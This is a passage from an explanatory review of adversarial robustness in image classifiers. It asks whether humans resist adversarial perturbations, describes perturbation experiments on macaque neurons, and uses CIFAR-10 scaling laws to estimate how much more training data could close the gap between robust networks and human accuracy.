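### Why human worst-case robustness is unknown

The strongest attacks on a network follow the gradient of its loss. Nobody can compute gradients through a human brain, so researchers construct perturbations that fool networks and test whether they also affect people. If the perturbations have no effect on people, they may be the wrong ones for human vision, or people may be robust.

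Such a test can make a vulnerable network look robust. The face classifier with a privacy defence would have looked robust if tested only with Square, which uses no gradients, but it failed completely under the full AutoAttack. Tests on people are even more limited, because a person can judge only a few hundred images in a session, whereas Square can query a network thousands of times about a single picture.

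Selecting images for their effect on networks also biases the comparison with people. Zimmerli and colleagues showed six people photographs covered with geometric masks, choosing the version that fooled some of the networks most often. The six averaged over 93% accuracy at every difficulty level. This confirms that people could still recognize the photographs, but no one had searched for the masks that confuse people most.

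Researchers disagree on how far people and networks agree when classifying adversarial images. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people could often anticipate the label a machine would give to images ranging from patterns like television static to altered photographs. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, attributed much of this agreement to educated guesses based on superficial features such as colour, and to the small number of labels people could choose from. When they controlled for such factors, agreement fell to near chance. If people and ordinary networks rely on such different features, it is unsurprising that people resist attacks designed for those networks, and this resistance is little evidence of how they would fare against attacks designed for people.

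### Experiments on people

Attacks on networks can nevertheless influence people. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) gave ten networks an extra layer that blurs pictures roughly as the eye does, then built perturbations that fooled all ten at once. Each colour value could change by up to 32/255, four times the usual limit on CIFAR-10. They showed the images to 38 people for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by high-contrast patterns to interrupt further processing. The participants had to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog.

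Any perturbation of this size makes a picture harder to see, so Elsayed and colleagues used the same perturbation flipped upside down as a control. Flipping removes its effect on networks but leaves its strength unchanged. People made more mistakes with the original perturbation than with the flipped one. In another test, people had to choose between two wrong labels. For example, they might see an airplane perturbed towards "dog" and have to call it a cat or a dog. They chose the targeted class more often than chance.

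The effect on people was small. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report an experiment of the same design and size, in which the perturbation raised people's error rate by 4 to 9 percentage points over the flipped control. The perturbations of Elsayed and colleagues fooled two networks that were not used to make them between 57% and 89% of the time. With unlimited time, people generally still saw the original class.

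Veerabadran and colleagues let people view images for as long as they wanted and used perturbations of only 2/255 to 16/255. In one experiment, 389 people saw pairs of images made from the same photograph. The researchers perturbed one towards, say, "cat" and the other towards "truck", then asked which looked more like a cat. In other blocks, they asked which looked more like a truck, so a general preference for the cleaner image could not explain the results.

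When people were forced to choose between near-identical images, their choices matched the perturbation on 52% of trials at a perturbation size of 2/255, compared with 50% for guessing. A network that the researchers had not used to construct the perturbations matched it on 85.3%. The effect on people was statistically reliable and grew with the size of the perturbation. But even at 16/255, people made relatively few errors when asked directly what a picture showed.

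Perturbations built on robust networks change people's answers far more than those built on ordinary networks. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, generated perturbations with ResNet-50s, some trained normally and others trained adversarially to make them robust. They showed the images to 119 people for 200 milliseconds each and asked them to choose among nine animal classes. Perturbations from the ordinary network had almost no effect. With the most effective robust network, about 90% of answers no longer named the original class. When the researchers targeted a particular class, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing.

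These perturbations had a Euclidean length of up to 30, which is large by the standards of robustness research. The images have 150,528 colour values on a scale from 0 to 1, so changing every value by 8/255 gives a length of

$$\sqrt{150{,}528}\times\frac{8}{255}\approx 12.2$$

A length of 30 corresponds to about 20/255 per value, or about five times the usual ImageNet limit of 4/255.

It is unclear whether people made mistakes at all with perturbations of this size. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2022) cites work showing that a perturbation length above 20 is enough to fool people by pasting another object into the picture. If a perturbed dog really looks like a bird, "bird" is a reasonable answer, and a robust classifier should perhaps give it too. However, the specific perturbation mattered, because blending in photographs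 of the target class at the same length had no effect.

Gaziv and colleagues also compared people with a second robust ResNet-50, trained in the same way as the one that generated the attack. Perturbations had to be about twice as strong to disrupt people as much as the network. That factor probably overstates people's relative robustness, since the attack came from a near copy of the network, not of the human visual system.

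There is little evidence on how people see images perturbed within the usual limit. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports that an audience consistently misread two CIFAR-100 images, perturbed within 8/255, in the same way as the attacked network. Because the images were hand-picked and the audience chose from a short list of answers, this result cannot establish how often such errors happen. Bartoldson and colleagues ran a more systematic test on images that had fooled their best CIFAR-10 model, but with only three people.

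### How well robust networks stand in for people

An attack built on a robust network finds a person's weak points only where the network and the person respond to images similarly. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, looked for images on which networks and people differ. They used an image generator and four robust ImageNet classifiers to produce 1,008 pictures, each of which two of the classifiers confidently assigned to different classes. Sixty people then chose between those two classes, with ten judging each picture.

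None of the four classifiers predicted people's choices clearly better than the others, with accuracies from 48.6% to 51.3%. The average had to be close to 50% because people had only two answers to choose from on each picture, and the two classifiers being compared always gave different ones, so each response matched exactly one of them.

A fairer test used 17 other robust classifiers that had not been used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. These classifiers therefore capture much of human perception but miss a substantial part, at least on pictures chosen to be difficult. An attacker who relies on them will probably miss some perturbations that would work on people.

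Human and network perception also overlap. In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated images of digits that lie on the boundary between two classes for a network. The 246 participants, tested over 116,715 trials, also varied in how they read these images. Better models of human vision should therefore make better attacks on people, and current results set only a lower bound on human vulnerability.

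### Attacks on neurons in the monkey brain

Guo and colleagues came closer to a direct attack by recording from the brain itself. They implanted electrodes in a macaque's inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the visual pathway that recognizes objects, and measured activity at 21 sites. Since they had no gradients for the brain, they trained a network to imitate the sites and attacked that instead:

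1. They used the network to compute perturbations that should change a site's activity as much as possible.
2. They showed the monkey the original and perturbed pictures and recorded the responses.
3. They retrained the network on those responses and started again the next day, for six days in all.

For a site with response *r*(*x*) to picture *x*, they defined the sensitivity to perturbations of length ε as

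$$\tilde{s}(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\varepsilon}\lvert r(x)-r(x+\delta)\rvert\Big]$$

where σ is the standard deviation of the site's response across ordinary pictures. Dividing by σ makes it possible to compare brain sites, which produce electrical spikes, with the artificial units of a network.

The sites were about a tenth as sensitive as units in an ordinary ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than units in two adversarially trained networks. Perturbations of length 10, or about 6.6/255 per value, could drive sites to 310 spikes per second on pictures from the categories that normally evoked the weakest responses, compared with an average of 216 on their preferred categories.

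As the imitation network improved between the second day and the sixth, the change that Guo and colleagues could produce with the smallest perturbations grew 2.7-fold. These perturbations had a length of 1, and people who tried to detect them were right 51% of the time, no better than guessing. If the experiment had stopped on the second day, the sites would have seemed much more robust. A better imitation network might allow an even larger change.

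*Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations* (Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues, 2025) later extended this to more animals and to groups of neurons. Nearly imperceptible changes to pictures shifted the activity of about ten sites at a time in a chosen pattern. Across four experiments in three macaques, the typical shift was 2.7 times the normal variation in the sites' responses. The network used to design the changes had predicted a larger shift.

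These results don't prove that the animals misjudged the pictures. Guo and colleagues suggested two explanations for why perception seems stable when neurons are so sensitive. Recognition may be less robust than it seems, or the brain may correct the errors by combining many neurons or at a later stage. The second explanation is slightly less plausible because ten sites could be steered together, but ten sites are a tiny fraction of the area. The researchers proposed repeating the cycle of attack and retraining with people's judgments instead of neural responses, which would be the closest equivalent to running PGD on a person.

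The second premise is therefore unproven. People resist attacks that defeat ordinary networks, but nobody knows how accurate they are under the worst perturbation within 8/255. The neural data don't even establish that the primate visual system is more robust than a good adversarially trained network.

### What a robust human would prove

If people turn out to be highly robust after relatively little experience, that would refute the claim that every learner needs an enormous sample. It would also show that a robust classifier for natural images exists and that a physical system can learn it.

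The human example would not contradict the theorem of Schmidt and colleagues, whose lower bound assumes a learner with no prior knowledge of the class averages. A child's brain does not fit that assumption. A convolutional network that starts from random weights may still need hundreds of millions of images to reach the same robustness. The human example would then be a reason to look for the prior knowledge the network lacks, but would not supply it.

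Evolution is an obvious source of built-in visual knowledge. Ancestors who failed to recognize food or predators in rain or darkness left fewer descendants, and Huber and colleagues point out that this favours learning from little data. But the genome is too small to contain a finished classifier, since it holds less than a gigabyte of information and Orhan puts the number of connections devoted to vision at about 100 trillion. It can pass on a wiring plan and rules for learning, much like the knowledge built into the design of a convolutional network.

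Continuous experience could also replace labels. When a cat walks across a room, a child gets many views that must all belong to the same animal, even if someone says "cat" only once. In the earlier worked example of the two-Gaussian model, one labelled image gave a robust accuracy of about 2%, while ten gave over 99.9%. In that model, a learner that watches one object for ten frames with independent noise can average the frames and do as well with one label as with ten.

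Real frames resemble one another, which reduces the benefit. If the noise in any two frames has a correlation of 0.5, ten frames are worth only

$$\frac{10}{1+9\times 0.5}\approx 1.8$$

independent examples, and robust accuracy is about 19%. Motion helps most when it changes what is irrelevant, such as the lighting or the angle, while the object stays the same.

The order of experience may matter as well. Newborns have blurred, low-contrast vision that improves over years. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) imitated this in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* by gradually improving the sharpness, contrast and colour of training images. They tested a ResNet-50 on pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. The share of decisions based on shape rose from 34% to 70%, while ordinary accuracy rose from 63.0% to 65.0%.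 A version tuned more strongly for shape reached 90%, within the human range. Presenting the same stages in random order gave a weaker effect.

Lu and colleagues also report greater resistance to adversarial attacks with no increase in the number of images. This supports the view that how a network learns can make up for some missing data, although a network can rely on shape without being robust.

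Huber and colleagues also suggest that people may generate some of their own training data by recombining memories in imagination and dreams. This would closely resemble the CIFAR-10 experiments, in which a diffusion model turned 50,000 photographs into millions of useful training images. If the brain does something similar, counting only what reaches the eyes understates how many examples it has learned from.

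### How to tell the sources apart

Testing infants would help to separate the effects of evolution from those of experience. The youngest children in the study by Huber and colleagues were four, so they already had years of visual experience. Robustness soon after birth would point to inherited structure, while a gradual rise would point to learning. There is already some evidence that early experience matters. Lu and colleagues cite children who had lasting difficulty recognizing how the parts of an object fit together after their cataracts were removed.

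Networks allow cleaner comparisons because researchers can change one factor at a time. Training one network on continuous video and another on the same frames in random order would isolate the effect of continuity, provided that both were trained with the same labels and tested with the same gradient-based attack. Veerabadran and colleagues list studies in which training on several tasks, representing depth or adding feedback connections made networks more robust. These results suggest possible explanations for human robustness, but a feature that helps a network is not necessarily the reason people are robust.

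If feedback from later to earlier visual areas makes people robust, they should be easier to fool when they have less viewing time, because those signals take time to arrive. The results of Elsayed and colleagues fit this prediction, since their perturbations caused errors after about 70 milliseconds of viewing but rarely when viewing time was unlimited. Their feedback explanation could still be wrong, because perturbations built on networks without feedback may simply not work once a person's feedback connections are active.

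In Gaziv and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference. This suggests that feedback does not protect people from perturbations of that kind. But the researchers showed a blank screen after each picture instead of a pattern that interrupts processing, so the brain could keep processing the image after it disappeared. Repeating the experiment with such a pattern, and with perturbations within 8/255, would give a clearer answer.

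## How much of the shortfall more data could close

Researchers have trained enough robust networks on CIFAR-10 to estimate roughly how much robustness could still improve with more images. The main tool is a scaling law, a formula fitted to many training runs that predicts the results of larger ones.

### A formula with three terms

Bartoldson and colleagues adversarially trained eight WideResNets, with 6 to 316 million parameters, on synthetic images from seven sources of different quality. The training sets ranged from 5 to 100 million images. Including one larger run, this gave 233 combinations of network and dataset. Their main formula for the loss on attacked test images is

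$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B'}{D^{\beta}}+E'$$

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training images. The first term is the loss caused by the limited size of the network. With the fitted exponent α = 0.24, ten times as many parameters reduce it to 58% of its previous value. The second is the loss caused by the limited number of images, and with β = 0.23 it shrinks at almost the same rate. *E*′ is the loss that remains however large the network and the dataset become.

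Image quality enters through *B*′ and *E*′. Written in terms of FID, the distance between generated and real images, they are

$$B'=B\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{-0.28},\qquad E'=E\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{0.16}$$

The other fitted constants are *A* = 6.69, *B* = 9.89 and *E* = 0.48. Worse images raise *E*′, so the loss levels off at a higher value when training on them. They also lower *B*′, which means there is less to gain from adding more of them.

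The researchers fitted most of the constants to runs with their best images (FID 1.65) and the two quality exponents to runs with three other sources. The formula then predicted the losses for two held-out sources. It fitted poorly when they included the worst images (FID 35.54). They also left out small networks trained on many good images, which did worse than the formula predicts, so the formula describes networks that are large enough for their data.

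The law also gives the best balance between network size and data for a given amount of computation. The two should grow at about the same rate, so four times the computation calls for roughly twice the parameters and twice the images. By this standard, the previous record holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for its training set. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a network with 79 million parameters on more images, and robust accuracy rose from 70.69% to 71.59%.

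### The loss at the best run

The best network on RobustBench has 366 million parameters and processed 500 million images, counting repeats. If we take the FID as 1.65, the formula splits the network's loss as follows.

| Source of loss | Calculation | Loss | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the network | 6.69 / (366 million)^0.24 | 0.059 | 8% |
| Number of images | 7.53 / (500 million)^0.23 | 0.075 | 11% |
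| Irreducible at this image quality | 0.48 × 2.65^0.16 | 0.561 | 81% |
| Total | | 0.695 | |

The 81% is a share of the network's TRADES loss, so it does not mean that 81% of the network's mistakes are unavoidable. The TRADES loss adds the ordinary loss on the clean image to five times the shift in the output under attack. Suppose there are two classes, and a network gives the right one a probability of 70% without an attack and 60% with one. It classifies the image correctly both times, but its loss is 0.357 + 0.108, or about 0.465. If every image in the test set were like this, the loss would be close to the formula's lowest possible value, 0.48, and robust accuracy would be 100%.

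To get from loss to accuracy, Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a straight line to their runs:

$$\text{robust accuracy (\%)}\approx 125.75-74.96\,L$$

For the best run, the line predicts 73.6% accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack. Accuracy under this attack tends to be about a point higher than under AutoAttack, so the network's actual 73.71% under AutoAttack is slightly better than predicted. On this scale, the limited number of images lowers the network's robust accuracy by 5.6 points, and its limited size lowers it by 4.4.

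### The predicted ceiling and the cost of approaching it

With an unlimited network and unlimited images of perfect quality, the loss falls to 0.48 and the line gives a robust accuracy of 89.8%, which is the predicted ceiling near 90%. The predicted ceiling falls to 83.7% with the best-quality images available to Bartoldson and colleagues, and to 75.8% with images that have an FID of 6.79.

Getting close to the ceiling would take an enormous amount of computation. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that human-level robustness would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, even with unlimited perfect images. That is about 700 million times the computation of their best run, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. Under the fitted formula, the best network for this budget would have about 3 trillion parameters, train on 45 trillion tiny images, and reach 88.7%. This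 is only approximately human-level, because the researchers estimate human accuracy at 90.46%, slightly above the formula's ceiling.

These predictions depend heavily on the form of the equation. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted two other equations to their runs, one with no minimum loss and one in which poor image quality limits the benefit of more images. All three fit the existing runs fairly well. At 10^25 operations, about 7,000 times as many as the best run used, they predict losses of 0.50, 0.61 and 0.63 for images of the same quality. The line converts these to robust accuracies of 88%, 80% and 79%. The predictions already differ by up to nine percentage points at this scale, which is only a hundred-thousandth of 10^30 operations.

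The conversion from loss to accuracy is also uncertain. The line gives an accuracy above 100% for any loss below 0.34, so the true relationship must curve somewhere. By the formula, the lowest loss in the runs used to fit the line was about 0.73, and the predicted ceiling depends on extending the line to 0.48. The ceiling also shifts with small changes in the formula's fit. The version in which image quality limits the benefit of more data has a minimum loss of 0.52 instead of 0.48, which lowers the ceiling to 86.8%.

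Assuming perfect image quality is another extrapolation, because no generator in the study had an FID below 1.65. A lower FID does not guarantee a more robust network, as the comparison of StyleGAN2 with DDPM showed. Huang and colleagues doubt that quality is the main reason synthetic images help. They found that a network trained with synthetic images needed fewer independent directions in its internal features to classify accurately, and suggest this may be because generated images are easier to classify than real ones.

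Finally, the formula's constants describe WideResNets trained in one way. Wu and colleagues' vision transformer reached 74.97% with a sixth as many distinct synthetic images, so the formula cannot set a limit for every design. Its irreducible loss term may include weaknesses of the network or training method that a better design would remove.

### Other scaling laws

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, reached an even more pessimistic conclusion about computation. They trained 320 WideResNets on CIFAR-10, varying the network size, the training loss, the number of attack steps and the length of training. Some runs also used 1 million synthetic images. For each level of computation they took the best result and fitted

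$$\text{robust accuracy}=C\times(\text{operations})^{0.01}$$

Ten times as much computation multiplies robust accuracy by 10^0.01, or 1.023, which raises their best network's 60.14% by 1.4 points. Bartoldson and colleagues' formula gives a gain of about 2.4 points for the same increase, starting from their own best run and dividing the extra computation between parameters and images.

This exponent is too imprecise for long extrapolations. If it is exactly 0.01, going from 60.14% to 90.46% takes about 10^18 times as much computation. If it is 0.015, which could be rounded to 0.01 or 0.02, the factor is about 10^12. The power law also has no ceiling, so it would eventually predict more than 100%.

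Most of the extra computation in these runs did not go into new images, so the slower growth does not show that data matters little. Debenedetti and colleagues found that in the runs with synthetic images, accuracy improved faster with computation, the choice of training loss mattered less, and network size mattered more. The last finding agrees with Bartoldson and colleagues, who recommend a larger network for a larger dataset.

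Newer scaling studies, such as the comparison of 36 image models by Zimmerli and colleagues, cover different problems. Prach and Lampert added more training images for networks with provable robustness and found that the benefit eventually faded unless the networks also grew. *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval* (2025) studies models that search text collections. Their robustness followed a scaling law in model size and data size only after adversarial training. Such formulas may therefore work beyond images, but each task needs its own constants.

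### Images that no longer show their class

A ceiling below 100% would make sense if some attacked images no longer showed the original object. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this on the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images that their best network got wrong under AutoAttack. Three people labelled each attacked image and marked their confidence as low or high, then did the same for the original. The researchers also had GPT-4 label the attacked images.

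An attacked image counted as valid if at least two of the four raters chose the original class, or if one did with high confidence. Of the images, 1,902 were valid and 727 were invalid. For 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the raters chose the same wrong class. In one example, a horse had come to look like a dog. The other invalid images were too unclear to recognize.

The three people classified an average of about 1,675 of the 2,629 attacked images correctly. Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would also get the other 7,371 test images right, for a total of 9,046 out of 10,000, or 90.46%. They then repeated the calculation without the invalid images.

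| | All 10,000 test images | The 9,273 valid images |
|---|---|---|
| Best listed network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| Estimated average for people | 90.46% | 96.46% |
| Difference | 16.75 points | 16.97 points |

On these figures, people would miss 9.54% of the images, which is over a third of the network's 26.29-point shortfall from 100%. Excluding invalid images raises both scores by about six points, so it barely changes the gap between the network and people. Invalid images therefore justify lowering the target, but they do not explain why the network does worse than people.

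The human figure of 90.46% is rough. All three raters belonged to the research team and knew the images had been attacked. GPT-4 was right on only 44% of these images, so it is a weak check on the raters. The figure is also too high because it assumes perfect accuracy on the 7,371 images the raters were not asked to label, and people would make some mistakes on those.

The attack was also designed to fool the network. An attack designed to fool people would probably lower their accuracy further, so 90.46% does not measure worst-case human robustness.

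The score on valid images probably overstates the network's accuracy, because the researchers looked for invalid images only among the ones it misclassified. Some of the 7,371 images it classified "correctly" may also have stopped showing their original class, which would make the original label wrong for them.

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) shows that a network can gain robust accuracy by ignoring changes it ought to notice. The researchers tried to change what people see in an image while limiting the number of pixels they altered. They showed 100 of these images to 40 people, and for 55 of the images, at least 70% of people agreed on a new class. Models that were more robust in the usual sense tended to agree with people less often on images whose class had changed.

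The human estimate and the formula's ceiling are less than a point apart, which Bartoldson and colleagues take as support for both. The match is weak evidence because using a different equation moves the ceiling by three points. The human estimate also depends on which network is attacked. Perturbations built on robust networks affect people much more than those built on ordinary ones, so attacks on a future, more robust network might produce more invalid images. Also, 90.46% is not a strict limit, because a network could recover the original class from traces that people cannot see.

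### The share closed so far

The share of a shortfall that a change has closed is

$$\text{share closed}=\frac{\text{accuracy after}-\text{accuracy before}}{\text{target}-\text{accuracy before}}$$

WideResNet-70-16 is the best network for this calculation, because RobustBench lists versions of it trained with several sets of extra images. Its robust accuracy was 57.14% without extra images and 70.69% with 50 million synthetic images from EDM. This gain of 13.55 points closed about 32% of the 42.86-point gap to 100%, or about 41% of the 33.32-point gap to the human estimate.

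| Comparison on WideResNet-70-16 | Gain | Share of distance to 100% | Share of distance to 90.46% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra images to 500,000 photographs | 8.73 points | 20% | 26% |
| No extra images to 100 million DDPM images | 8.96 points | 21% | 27% |
| No extra images to 50 million EDM images | 13.55 points | 32% | 41% |
| 1 million DDPM images to 50 million EDM images | 6.49 points | 18% | 25% |

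Extra images closed a smaller share of the shortfall if the target is the network's own clean accuracy. They raised clean accuracy too, from 85.29% to 93.25%, so the gap between clean and robust accuracy shrank by only 20%, from 28.15 to 22.56 points. The share is smaller still when measured from an ordinarily trained network with 0% robust accuracy. Of the 70.69 points gained over that network, 57.14 came with adversarial training on the original photographs and 13.55, or 19%, came with the extra images.

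Data accounts for only part of the 13.55-point gain, because the network with EDM images also trained for ten times as many epochs, with other changes to the recipe. Such changes can have a large effect. When Debenedetti and colleagues tried to reproduce a published result for this architecture with 1 million synthetic images, they got 59.92% instead of 63.58% despite checking their settings carefully, a difference equal to more than a quarter of the whole gain.

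Wang and colleagues' runs with 20 million synthetic images on the smaller WideResNet-28-10 make it possible to roughly separate the effect of more data from that of longer training. Of the total gain of 12.94 points, 72% came from adding the images and 28% from then training six times as long. The images alone closed 20% of the distance to 100%, and both changes together closed 28%. Part of the gain from longer training is arguably due to the data as well, because training longer without the extra images made the network worse.

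If the larger network's gain divides in the same way, extra images alone closed a little under a quarter of its gap to 100%, or about 30% of its gap to the human estimate.

### What more images could still add

The best listed network is 26.29 points short of 100% and 16.75 points short of the human estimate. The scaling law gives the following gains for more or better images if the network stays the same size.

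| Training images | Predicted gain |
|---|---|
| 5 billion, present quality | 2.3 points |
| 50 billion, present quality | 3.7 points |
| Unlimited, present quality | 5.6 points |
| 500 million, perfect quality | 4.3 points |
| 5 billion, perfect quality | 7.3 points |
| Unlimited, perfect quality | 11.7 points |

Making the network unlimited as well would add another 4.4 points and reach the ceiling. But the law describes single-pass training, so its figures for more images include the benefit of longer training. With the length of training fixed, Wang and colleagues gained only 0.5 to 0.8 points from their last tenfold increase in images.

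These two kinds of evidence lead to very different estimates. In the next table, "feasible" means ten times as many images as the best run used.

| Estimate | Main assumption | Gain | Share of distance to 100% | Share of distance to 90.46% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible data, low | More distinct images but no extra training | 0.5 points | 2% | 3% |
| Feasible data, high | 5 billion images as good as photographs, each used once | 7.3 points | 28% | 44% |
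| Unlimited data, low | Each further tenfold increase adds half as much as the last | 1 point | 4% | 6% |
| Unlimited data, high | Unlimited images as good as photographs | 11.7 points | 45% | 70% |

The low estimates may be too low for the best current networks, because they rely on gains measured on a network with a tenth as many parameters. The assumption that the gain halves each time is a guess, although those measured gains fell even faster.

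The high estimates rest on optimistic assumptions about image quality. More than half of the 7.3 points would come from making the generated images as good as photographs, and only 2.3 from generating ten times as many at the current quality. Whether better images count as more data depends partly on the definition. Researchers can improve a generator by training it on new photographs, which would be more data in the ordinary sense, or by improving its design and training it on the same photographs, as happened when EDM replaced DDPM.

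Ten times as many images of present quality, with enough extra training to use them, seems most likely to add 1 to 2.5 points. Even the high estimate for feasible data would leave the network at about 81%, 19 points short of 100% and more than 9 short of the human estimate. Closing the rest of the gap would take a better network or training method, or an attack that no longer produces invalid images.

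### ImageNet and other threat models

The same accounting is not yet possible for ImageNet, because the largest improvements there, such as the 11.4-point gain that *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reported over the previous record, came from changing the data, the model and the training method together.

Huang and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by training two networks on ImageNet with and without 4 million synthetic images. At a perturbation limit of 4/255, the added images raised robust accuracy from 49.40% to 54.34% for a convolutional network and from 51.62% to 54.88% for a vision transformer. These gains closed 10% and 7% of the distance to 100%. But both networks had already been pretrained on another large image collection, and the comparison does not count that data. Nobody has estimated how many ImageNet pictures become invalid at this limit, so there is no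 figure for human accuracy to use as a target.

Gains under one threat model may not carry over to another. Huang and colleagues also tested these networks against perturbations limited by their Euclidean length, a type of attack that neither network was trained against. The synthetic images raised the convolutional network's accuracy under this attack by 3.5 points but lowered the transformer's by 2.5.

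Results on CIFAR-10 are also mixed. WideResNet-70-16 with 50 million synthetic images beat WideResNet-28-10 with 20 million by 3.4 points under the usual attack at 8/255. Under a Euclidean limit of 0.5, the larger model scored slightly lower, 69.78% against 70.25%.

At an attack limit of 2/255, WideResNet-70-16 has 89.71% robust accuracy and 93.25% clean accuracy, so about two-thirds of its shortfall from 100% comes from images it misclassifies without any attack. Smaller perturbations should also produce fewer invalid images, which would put the human target closer to 100%. An estimate for another dataset or limit would need its own human ratings and training runs that separately vary the number of images, their quality and the size of the network.
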